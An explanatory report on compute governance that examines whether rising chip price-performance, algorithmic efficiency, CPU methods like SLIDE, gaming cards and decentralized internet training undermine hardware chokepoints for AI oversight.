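# Falling hardware costs and the spread of AI chips as a challenge to compute chokepoints

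## What is a compute chokepoint, and how could cheaper chips weaken it?

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through hardware. Compute is the computing power, supplied by physical chips, that is used to train or run an AI system. The most capable systems need thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make, so a government that wants to know who is building such a system, or to stop them, can monitor or restrict access to the chips. A compute chokepoint is any place in the supply or hosting of AI chips where a few firms or states can grant, monitor or deny access. Researchers developed this idea between 2021 and 2023, and critics objected almost at once that falling hardware costs would put large-scale training within reach of too many people to police.

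### Compute, FLOP and training runs

Compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a number. Newspapers often confuse the total FLOP used in a training run with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. During training, a model learns from very large amounts of text, images or other data. A training run is one such process from start to finish, and it usually takes weeks or months on many linked chips. Running one copy of the finished model, called inference, takes far less compute.

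Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for governing compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They used an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of that period, has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second, and they assumed that a training run achieves 30% of that peak. A run of GPT-4's size would then take about 19 million chip-hours, or roughly 8,700 H100s working for 90 days. At their rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour, it would cost about $105 million.

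An AI chip is a processor built or adapted for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games. They also suit AI because rendering a game and training a neural network both require doing the same simple calculation an enormous number of times at once. Manufacturers have since added features for AI, especially very fast links between chips, and Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Consumer hardware means gaming graphics cards and the general-purpose processors (CPUs) in laptops and phones. Sastry and colleagues estimated that in 2022 high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

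### Why chips rather than data or algorithms

Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms (the methods by which a model learns). In the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, explained why he chose to focus on chips. Anyone can easily copy an algorithm or a dataset, but a chip is a physical object, and while one person uses its full capacity, nobody else can use it. Whoever holds the chip can also refuse others access, a property Heim called excludability. States have tried to withhold algorithms too, with poor results. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method.

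The other property Heim identifies is that compute is quantifiable. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has, and how fast they are, can calculate the most FLOP it could have used in a given month. Data has no comparable measure, since a gigabyte of Wikipedia and a gigabyte of Reddit are not equally useful to a developer, and algorithms are even harder to quantify. Sastry and colleagues add that large clusters are easy to detect. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

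Compute chokepoints matter for AI only if more compute yields more capable models, as it has so far. Researchers have found scaling laws, which show that a model's performance improves predictably as developers use more compute to train it. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010. Heim said his argument would fail if someone found a way to train GPT-4 on a smartphone.

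Counting chips also has limits, because a count gives an upper bound on what their owner could train but doesn't show what the training is for. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, pointed out that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware, and differ at most in code and data. The framing of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" has outlasted much of the detail behind it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still uses that framing, but criticizes policy instruments for assuming the technical means of control without demonstrating them.

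### A short supply chain

Three companies dominate the making of advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs chips but doesn't manufacture them. Fortune (2024) put its share at more than 90% of the chips used for AI development. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures chips that other firms design and has a near-monopoly on the production of AI chips. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch firm whose extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the circuits onto silicon. ASML was still the only maker of these machines in January 2026, according to Reuters' *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026).

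A state can influence the supply chain without hosting one of these firms. ASML and TSMC are both headquartered outside the United States, but American companies supply software and lasers for ASML's machines, and Heim described how Washington can use that dependence to get allies to follow its export rules.

The data centers that run the finished chips are another chokepoint, further down the supply chain. Most AI developers either belong to a large cloud company or rent from one. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any moment, while a government would find it much harder to recall a chip that has already left the country. Ownership has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

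Heim divided these advantages into two kinds. He called excludability and quantifiability "fundamental features" of compute, but the concentration of supply only a "state of affairs", which was convenient and, in his view, unlikely to change soon, but resulted from how the industry happened to develop. The distinction is sound, but the practical value of excludability and quantifiability also depends on a state of affairs. They are useful only while the relevant chips are few, costly and gathered in large buildings. Someone could count or withhold the chips in internet-connected lightbulbs, for example, but no regulator would try.

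One of Heim's own estimates has dated quickly. In June 2023 he estimated that fewer than ten data centres in the world could train the largest models of the day. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that by December 2025 a single site, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size every month. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites by September 2026, and those held only an estimated 44% of global AI compute. The number of sites able to train a GPT-4 has surely passed ten by a wide margin, though these figures don't establish how many can train the best model of 2026.

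### The proposals of 2021 to 2023

Heim's 2021 series *Transformative AI and Compute* gave the goal as restricting less cautious actors' access to compute, but said there was no consensus yet on concrete policies. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to China of chips that exceeded set limits on both computing speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with a version whose links ran at about 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600. In March 2023 Shavit proposed a way to monitor large training runs. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory, developers would keep records to account for every snapshot, inspectors would check a random sample of chips, and governments would track new chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Others wanted developers to hold a licence before using large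 amounts of AI compute. Heim suggested a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips, and he and others discussed building mechanisms into chips that might prevent them from running without a valid permit. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required American companies to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a rule, which applies above a set amount of training compute, is called a compute threshold.

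### Three ways the lever could weaken

People who say hardware progress will defeat these schemes may mean any of three developments. Each affects a different point in the chain, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

As chips get cheaper, their price-performance rises, meaning that each dollar of hardware buys more FLOP per second. If price-performance doubles and rental prices follow, the $105 million run in the example above costs about $52 million. More buyers can then afford enough chips, so a regulator has more buyers to watch. This happens without anyone evading controls, since the new chips still come from TSMC and a government can still see them leave the factory. Faster chips also make a run harder to detect, because it needs fewer of them and fits in a smaller building with a smaller power supply.

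Better algorithms also lower the cost of training, by reducing the number of FLOP needed to reach a given performance. Researchers call this rising algorithmic efficiency. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) combine hardware and algorithmic improvements into "compute efficiency", the model performance that a dollar of training compute buys. Because either kind of improvement can make a model cheaper to train, a fall in training cost does not by itself show that hardware was responsible.

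Consumer hardware could weaken the chokepoint by substituting for AI chips. The American export controls deliberately exempted gaming cards, and Shavit's scheme excluded personal devices. A developer who could link enough gaming cards to train a large model would therefore bypass the controls on AI chips. Sastry and colleagues accepted that "no foundational facts" rule this out, though they expected worse performance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise warns that the types of compute usable for AI development could change, though it treats specialised chips as a strong point of control. Extending the rules to gaming cards would not be an easy fix. Shavit rejected enforcement at that level on ethical grounds, writing that it would mean surveilling citizens' use of their own computers.

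A new rule on sales cannot remove the installed base, which is all the chips already sold and still working. Shavit counted hundreds of thousands of AI chips already in customers' hands in 2023. Many lacked the security features that the monitoring scheme needed, and governments might not be able to find some of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that many chips from 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. Their share of the total is shrinking, however. According to the same source, sales have grown so fast that the latest two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI compute even if no chip ever wore out.

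Shavit recognized that inspectors under the scheme cannot reliably catch a training run small enough to fit on unmonitored old chips and consumer chips. Whether this is a serious defect depends on what the scheme is for.

### The frontier and a fixed capability

A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date, so the standard keeps rising. GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023 and is now far behind it. Compute governance might aim to keep certain actors from reaching the frontier as it moves, or from reaching a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help design a dangerous pathogen. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call this a question of relative versus absolute capabilities, and say the answer largely determines the extent to which greater efficiency undermines compute governance.

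The two aims address different concerns. A government that worries about a rival's military or economic strength cares mostly about the gap between the rival's best models and its own. If the rival's models this year match the government's from last year, the policy may still be working. A government that worries about terrorists can't rely on that gap, because a model that can help design a pathogen keeps that ability even after someone else trains a better model.

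Cheaper chips bring a fixed capability within reach of more actors every year, and nothing in the hardware trend reverses that. Their effect at the frontier is uncertain, because the richest developers buy the cheaper chips too and can use them to move further ahead. This is the proponents' main reply to the objection. A critic who predicts that a small company will one day train a model as capable as GPT-4 and a proponent who predicts that no small company will train the best model of that day can therefore both be right.

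Lawmakers who set a compute threshold have to choose between keeping the list of regulated models short and continuing to cover models of a given size. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP would grow from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. If the threshold stayed there, regulators would have about twenty times as many models to supervise. Raising it to keep pace with the frontier would shorten the list again, but regulators would stop supervising models of a size that once seemed to need it.

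## How much of the fall in training cost comes from cheaper hardware?

Better hardware and better algorithms both make training cheaper. The argument that cheap chips will defeat compute governance is about hardware, so it depends first on how fast the price of a FLOP has fallen.

### How researchers measure price-performance

Researchers estimate how quickly hardware is getting cheaper by dividing each chip's peak speed, taken from its specification sheet, by its price and fitting a growth curve to chips released over many years. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of Epoch AI did this for 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. They found that FLOP per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across the full sample and every 2.07 years for the 26 models that machine-learning researchers commonly used. They trusted the slower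 figure more because, if laboratories had simply spent more on top chips over time, the trend for their chips would look steeper even though hardware was improving no faster.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, 2023) covers 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023, with usable prices for 33 of them. Some chips, such as Google's TPUs, had no sale price, so the paper used Google's rental price minus an assumed profit margin of 40%. The best available estimate in late 2023 was the paper's finding that performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 2.9.

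Both headline figures count 32-bit operations, so they leave out the speedup from smaller number formats and specialised circuits. A chip can do more calculations per second when it stores each number in fewer bits, though the numbers are then less precise. Neural networks tolerate the imprecision, so developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and smaller ones. Manufacturers have also added tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos estimated that AI chips run on average about eight times faster with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores than with ordinary 32-bit numbers, and the H100 about fifteen times faster. At the usual pace of improvement, an eightfold gain takes about seven years.

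Hardware gains can also be overstated. In 2024 Nvidia presented a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years by comparing a 2016 chip's speed in 16-bit numbers with a 2024 chip's speed in 4-bit numbers. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues object in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that bit lengths cannot keep shrinking. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, so the change of format explains about a factor of four. Nvidia's figure for the newer chip also assumes that it can skip zeros in the data, which accounts for up to another factor of two.

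Del Sozzo and colleagues analysed each number format separately, using data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. They used tensor-core speeds for chips that had tensor cores. Speed per dollar rose by 41% a year for 16-bit numbers and 31% a year for 32-bit numbers, while memory bandwidth per dollar rose by only about 8% a year. The price data are the weak part of the study. Nvidia typically announces no retail price for its best chips and large customers negotiate privately, so the per-dollar analysis excludes about a third of the GPUs.

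The most useful current estimate, from Epoch AI, is that the price-performance of the chips buyers purchased rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The estimate covers 24 chips, weighted by how much buyers spent on each one in each quarter. To compare different number formats, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits.

| Study | Chips | What it counts | Doubling time |
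|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit speed per dollar | 2.5 years |
| Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos | 33 AI chips, 2010–2023 | 32-bit speed per dollar | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit speed per dollar | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same | 16-bit speed per dollar | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI | 24 AI chips, 2023–2025, weighted by spending | All formats, adjusted for bits | 1.7 years |

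The results are close, considering how much the methods differ. The rate of improvement may have risen somewhat since 2023, but three years is a short period, and most of the gain came within about a year. Epoch AI found almost no improvement until mid-2024. Price-performance then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

All these figures leave out running costs. Our World in Data's chart *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, explicitly excludes electricity, cooling and infrastructure. Electricity would add little. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so a year of constant use takes some 6,100 kilowatt-hours, or about $600 at an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip itself cost around $26,000 in 2025. Whether power becomes a larger share of the cost over time again depends on the number format. Hobbhahn,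 Heim and Aydos found that 32-bit speed per watt doubled only every three years, more slowly than speed per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, among the best Nvidia chips of each year, 16-bit speed per watt rose by 55% a year, faster than speed per dollar.

### What buyers paid in 2025 and 2026

New AI chips cost more than their predecessors, but their performance has risen faster than their price. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that launch prices of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose by about 15% a year. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is roughly 200 times as powerful. Intel's processors, by contrast, became cheaper as they improved. A study cited by Pilz and colleagues found that their consumer prices fell by 42% a year from 2004 to 2013, while their performance rose by 29% a year. Older AI chips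 also lose little of their price while they stay on sale. Epoch AI puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of 13%.

Nearly all the improvement therefore goes to buyers of the newest generation. This weakens the objection a little, because a government can track new chips more easily than old ones. Some of the chips with the best performance per dollar are not on general sale. Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, but Epoch AI bases that figure on what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Anyone who rents the chip from Google also pays Google's margin.

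Small developers are more likely to rent chips than to buy them, and rents have both fallen and risen since 2024. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, reported that an index of H100 rents dropped from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, as hundreds of new providers entered the market. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents were up 40%. The research firm attributed the rise to surging demand for AI coding tools and open models and to new funding for AI companies, and said the same demand had driven up the price of memory chips.

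The increases continued into the autumn. When IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, checked price lists on 10 October 2026, Amazon's price for reserved blocks of H100s had risen from $5.19 an hour to $5.97 since August, and Runpod, a smaller provider, had raised its price from $3.29 to $3.99. Lambda charged $3.99, up from $2.99 in 2025. A training run of GPT-4's size, about 19 million H100-hours, would have cost roughly $56 million at Lambda's 2025 price and $75 million at its October 2026 price. If price-performance doubles every two years, that increase cancels about ten months of progress.

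The oldest chips became cheaper to rent, even as rents for newer ones rose. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the median rent of 17 GPU models in three groups by age. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour. It rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023, and from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group. The last increase overstates the shortage, because the newest group now includes more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's B300, that did not exist in October 2024.

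The shortage weakens the premise that training hardware keeps getting cheaper for everyone. In late 2026, a developer who rented H100s from one of these companies paid more for the same computation than a few months or a year earlier. But rents rose because demand exceeded supply, and they may fall again when supply catches up, as they did in 2025. A year of high rents does not undo the improvements in chip design and manufacture that lower the cost of computation.

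### How much comes from algorithms

Even without shortages, hardware costs fall slowly. A thousandfold fall takes ten halvings, which would take 20 years at one halving every two years, or about 17 years at Epoch AI's recent rate of one every 1.7 years. Any forecast of a thousandfold fall within five or ten years must therefore assume other gains, most of them from algorithmic efficiency.

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute different models needed to reach the same score. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) summarises the early work, which used ImageNet, a standard test in which a model labels photographs. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed for a given ImageNet score had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Hardware that doubled in performance every two years would have improved about 11-fold in that time.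 Erdil and Besiroglu later estimated that the compute requirement fell faster, halving about every nine months.

Efficiency may have improved unusually fast on ImageNet because many researchers worked for years on the same fixed test and learned quickly whether a change had helped. For that reason, Cotra assumed in a 2020 forecast of AI progress that efficiency in future large models would double only every two to three years.

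Later studies of language models do not support that caution. Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* has collected the main estimates. Ho and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold each year, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reached the same central figure in 2025. Scher's median estimate, also from 2025, was sixteenfold. The newsletter's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. It also compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and the size of the improvement implies that training efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year.

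These ranges are very wide because the data are poor. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and tests become too easy before anyone can trace a long trend. Some of the statistical models also assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any moment, which is clearly false. Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could reduce one published growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. The falling cost of running models gives the ranges some support. *The Price of Progress* (2025) divides the yearly fall in that cost by the yearly gain in hardware price-performance, and attributes about a threefold fall each year to algorithms. However, running a model and training one are different tasks and need not improve together.

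### Do small developers get the same gains?

The source of the gains is disputed, and it affects who can use them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed less compute for the same result, and its advantage grew with the size of the run, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. When this trend is extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP and later improvements are included, the total gain exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

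If this is right, much of the measured progress appears only with a great deal of compute, and a developer with a small budget would gain far less from the same published methods. But the evidence is thin. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 20,000-fold figure depends on extrapolating across another five orders of magnitude. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the past year, when, as *Gradient Updates* points out, models improved without much growth in training compute.

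Better data is the other likely source. Developers now filter their training text heavily and write some of it with other models. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency depends on leaving out the cost of training the teacher, as the usual estimates do. A developer can train cheaply this way only after someone richer has trained a good model and made its outputs available.

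### Scharre's thousandfold projection

Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, combined the two trends in March 2024. He assumed that hardware price-performance doubles every 2.1 years, a figure from Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, and that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, a figure from Ho and colleagues. He concluded that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years.

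Under Scharre's inputs, cheaper hardware halves the cost of training about 2.4 times in five years, making it 5.2 times cheaper. More efficient algorithms halve the cost about 7.1 times, making it 141 times cheaper. Together they cut the cost by a factor of about 740, which Scharre rounds up to 1,000. Hardware accounts for 2.4 of the 9.5 halvings, or a quarter.

Scharre estimated that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in President Biden's executive order, would cost $155 million in 2024. With better hardware alone, that run would still cost $30 million in 2029. If a developer also used better algorithms to reach the same performance with fewer FLOP, the cost would be below $1 million by 2028.

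Nearly all the uncertainty also comes from the algorithmic part. Over five years, Scharre's range for hardware progress implies that costs fall by a factor of 3 to 9, while his range for algorithmic progress implies a factor of about 25 to 2,600. "A thousandfold in five years" is therefore a reasonable central guess, but a hundredfold would fit the same evidence.

Newer estimates change hardware's share, but hardware is still not the main cause. If hardware improves 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and algorithms improve threefold, hardware accounts for a little over a quarter of the halvings in training cost. Its share is about 15% if algorithms improve tenfold a year, and just over a third if they only double. The split is imprecise because chips gain speed from shorter number formats only after researchers learn how to train with them. Counting those gains as algorithmic would shrink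 hardware's share further.

The price of an AI chip has mostly risen, but the computation a dollar buys has grown at a steady, modest rate, which explains perhaps a quarter of the fall in the cost of training a given capability. "Falling hardware costs" is therefore a poor name for the trend. Training costs would also keep falling without hardware improvements. Scharre calculated that a GPT-4-level model, which he took to cost $50 million in 2022, would cost $4 million in 2024 with both hardware and algorithmic progress, and $7 million with algorithmic progress alone.

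This is mostly bad news for compute governance. A government can deny a buyer the hardware gains by keeping new chips from them, but it cannot control access to a published training method in the same way. Scharre expected restrictions on compute to slow the spread of capabilities but not stop it. He added that the spread would also slow if leading laboratories kept their methods secret, as some had begun to do.

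## Can gaming cards and ordinary processors train frontier models?

Proposals to govern AI through its hardware have assumed from the start that advanced AI needs specialised chips. In March 2022 one researcher asked whether AI laboratories needed these chips or only found them convenient, and examined SLIDE, a method that seemed to make such chips unnecessary.

### SLIDE and training on CPUs

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, which training adjusts, and passes on the result. Standard software calculates every unit for every training example, and this huge amount of uniform arithmetic favours GPUs. But for any one example, many units contribute little or nothing. In *SLIDE*, Chen, Medini and colleagues (2019) proposed finding the few units that matter and skipping the rest.

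SLIDE uses a hash function, which assigns each item to one of many buckets and, in this case, tends to put similar items in the same bucket. The program first hashes every unit's weights. It then hashes each training example and looks in the matching buckets for units whose weights resemble the input, since those are likely to respond strongly. It calculates only those units' outputs, treats the others as zero and updates only the weights that connect active units. If 1% of the units in each layer are active, the program has to update only one weight in 10,000.

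Chen and colleagues tested this by training a network to recommend related products, using a dataset of 670,000 Amazon products. Two Intel processors with 44 cores between them finished training in one hour. An Nvidia V100, then a leading data-centre GPU, took 3.5 hours to reach the same accuracy with standard software.

The network in this test was very different from a language model. It had a single hidden layer of 128 units and an output layer with one unit for each of 670,000 products. More than 99% of the calculation took place in the output layer, and SLIDE could skip nearly all of it because only about 3,000 of those units were active for a typical example. A modern language model spreads its calculation over dozens of layers, so skipping work in any one of them would save less. The input data were also mostly zeros, which reduces a GPU's usual advantage. A follow-up with Intel, *Accelerating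 SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs* (2021), reported a further speedup of two to seven times over the earlier version of SLIDE on the same processors, not over a GPU.

The 2022 analysis accepted the results but doubted that the method would spread. Few others had adopted SLIDE in the three years since its publication, whereas the transformer had reached almost every area of AI in about the same length of time. The best hash function depends on the type of data, and many networks do not have such sparse activity. Nobody had shown that the method worked on very large systems, and the 44-core machine was no cheaper than the GPU.

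If the method had spread, however, buyers barred from AI chips could have bought used ordinary processors instead. Export rules could not easily have prevented this, because far more ordinary processors than AI chips are resold.

SLIDE's inventors founded a company, ThirdAI, to develop the method. In September 2023, ThirdAI (2023) announced a language model with 2.5 billion parameters that it had trained on ten Intel processors in 20 days. The company compared the model's abilities with those of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. A common rule estimates training compute at six FLOP per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). By that rule, training ThirdAI's model on 40 billion tokens required at most 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/33,000 of the estimate for GPT-4.

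ServiceNow, a business-software company, bought ThirdAI in 2025, according to *Ye C*, an engineer's career profile on The Org. A co-founder's profile on Stackforce describes ThirdAI's product as a platform for building chatbots, search tools and similar applications on CPUs. This business does not compete with the training of frontier models.

Skipping most of a network did become standard, but in a form that suits AI chips. Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3, divide their layers into large blocks and use only a few blocks for each token. The arithmetic within each block is dense, so GPUs handle it well. Developers got much of the reduction in computation while still using specialised hardware.

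### How a gaming card compares with an AI chip

Gaming cards are a stronger candidate than CPUs. They do the kind of arithmetic that training needs, people resell them in large numbers, and Nvidia builds them from the same basic designs as its data-centre chips. The RTX 5090, which Nvidia launched in January 2025 as its top gaming card, belongs to the same Blackwell generation as the B200. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications. Its prices are the RTX 5090's launch price, which many shops exceeded, Epoch AI's estimate for the H100 in 2025, and, for the B200, the range that Nvidia's chief executive gave for Blackwell chips in 2024.

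| | RTX 5090 (gaming) | H100 (data centre) | B200 (data centre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, trillion FLOP per second | 210 | 990 | 2,250 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB per second | 3.35 TB per second | 8 TB per second |
| Fastest link to other chips | 128 GB per second | 900 GB per second | 1,800 GB per second |
| Power | 575 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| Price | $2,000 | $26,000 | $30,000–40,000 |

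At these prices the gaming card delivers about 2.8 times as many FLOP per second per dollar as the H100, and between 1.4 and 1.9 times as many as the B200. Relative to its arithmetic speed, the gaming card also has more than twice as much memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its own memory) as either data-centre chip.

The RTX 5090's disadvantages are its small memory, its slow links to other chips and the power it needs for each calculation. Nvidia has also limited its speed for AI. Training software usually multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds the products in 32-bit precision to avoid accumulating errors. The RTX 5090 does this at half the speed it reaches when adding in 16 bits, while the data-centre chips are equally fast at both.

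The GPT-4-sized run in the first section takes 8,700 H100s 90 days. A developer would need about 41,000 RTX 5090s to match the peak speed of those H100s. On paper, the gaming cards are much cheaper, at $82 million against $226 million for the H100s. They would draw nearly 24 megawatts, four times as much as the H100s, so the site would be easier to notice. But 90 days of electricity would cost only about $5 million at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

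### What memory and communication take away

A developer cannot simply add up the speeds of 41,000 cards, because each card holds only a small part of a large model. Heim made this point in 2023 when Wiblin and Harris asked how soon an individual could train a GPT-4. He said GPU memory had grown "way slower" than arithmetic speed. A single chip might one day be fast enough for the job and still lack the memory to hold the model. Its owner would then have to keep part of the model on a hard disk, which would slow training severely, or buy many more chips just for their memory.

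Gaming cards' memory has also grown more slowly than their speed. Nvidia's top gaming card had 24 GB of memory in 2020 and 32 GB in 2025, an increase of a third, while its 16-bit speed roughly tripled.

Heim put the largest models of 2023 at half a terabyte to a terabyte. Storing a finished model of the smaller size would take 16 of the gaming cards. Training it takes far more memory, because the computer must also store the latest correction to each parameter, a more precise copy of it and two running averages. If each parameter in the finished model occupies 16 bits, a standard training method needs about eight times the model's size, or four terabytes. One copy of this data would fill 125 gaming cards, 50 H100s or 23 B200s, before counting intermediate results.

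Those cards have to exchange data constantly. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe how engineers handle this traffic in data centres. Chips within a server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, while servers exchange tens of gigabytes per second with each other, so engineers put the parts of the work that communicate most on chips in the same server. Gaming cards lack the special connectors used for the fastest exchange within a server. Their owner has to split the model in ways that need less communication, or let the cards sit idle while they wait for data.

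The loss in performance depends on the model and the software, but the prices above show how much loss a developer could accept. Counting only the price of the chips, gaming cards are cheaper than H100s unless they need at least 2.8 times as much peak speed to do the same work. Against B200s, the threshold is 1.4 to 1.9 times. The extra servers, cabling and electricity that gaming cards need would lower these thresholds. A developer who can buy new data-centre chips therefore has little reason to choose gaming cards for a large run, though one who cannot buy them might accept a much larger loss.

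### Training over the internet

Most gaming cards are in people's homes, so using them on a large scale would mean linking them over ordinary internet connections, which are thousands of times slower than the links in a data centre. In an example from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), participants with a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second each train a full copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, and share every correction with the others after every step. One exchange would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

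Researchers have made such training possible by greatly reducing how much participants need to communicate. Participants can train separately for many steps before they combine their results, and they can send only the largest corrections, in very few bits. Another approach gives each participant a few layers of the model instead of a full copy, so that a card with little memory can take part. Most of these methods make the trained model somewhat worse. Extending a trend measured on one to eight participants, Epoch AI estimates that a run with 10,000 would need six times as much compute as an ordinary run to reach the same performance. At that rate, the gaming cards in the example would cost more than twice as much as the H100s.

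*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes what the model's developers say is the largest run of this kind. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone could join without the organisers' approval, and a blockchain system scored each participant's contribution. The model scored 67.1% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as many tokens.

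Covenant-72B was an achievement in communication, but it did not use gaming cards. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to provide at least eight B200s, which would cost $240,000 or more. An earlier internet run, INTELLECT-1, used up to 112 H100s. Such runs could weaken a chokepoint that depends on large data centres, since the chips can be spread over many small sites, but participants still have to obtain AI chips, so the runs do not weaken control over their sale.

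The best evidence on gaming cards comes from a training run that Avraham and colleagues reported in July 2026. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, most with consumer GPUs, helped train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The organisers also supplied a few machines of their own. The system kept working as participants joined 669 times and left 607 times. Per unit of computing power, it processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster, and the model came close to the quality of one trained in the ordinary way.

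A loss of 37% is surprisingly small for machines on home connections. If the loss were the same at GPT-4's scale, the example would need about 65,000 gaming cards instead of 41,000, and they would still cost less than the H100s. But the run was tiny by frontier standards. It used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, which about 25 H100s could have done in the same 40 days at 30% of their peak speed.

It is unclear whether this efficiency would hold in a much larger model. Avraham and colleagues argue that size helps. As a model becomes wider and deeper, the computation per token grows much faster than the data each group of layers sends to the next, so slow connections matter less. That advantage is greatest if the number of groups stays the same, but each group then needs more memory, and a gaming card soon runs out. The developer has to divide the model among more cards, so each batch of data must cross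 the internet more times. Heim's point about memory therefore applies even though no participant has to hold the whole model.

| Training run | Main hardware | Training compute | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | H100s | 6 × 10²² FLOP | about 1/330 |
| Covenant-72B | B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | about 1/40 |
| Agora's 8.6-billion-parameter model | Mostly consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | about 1/770 |

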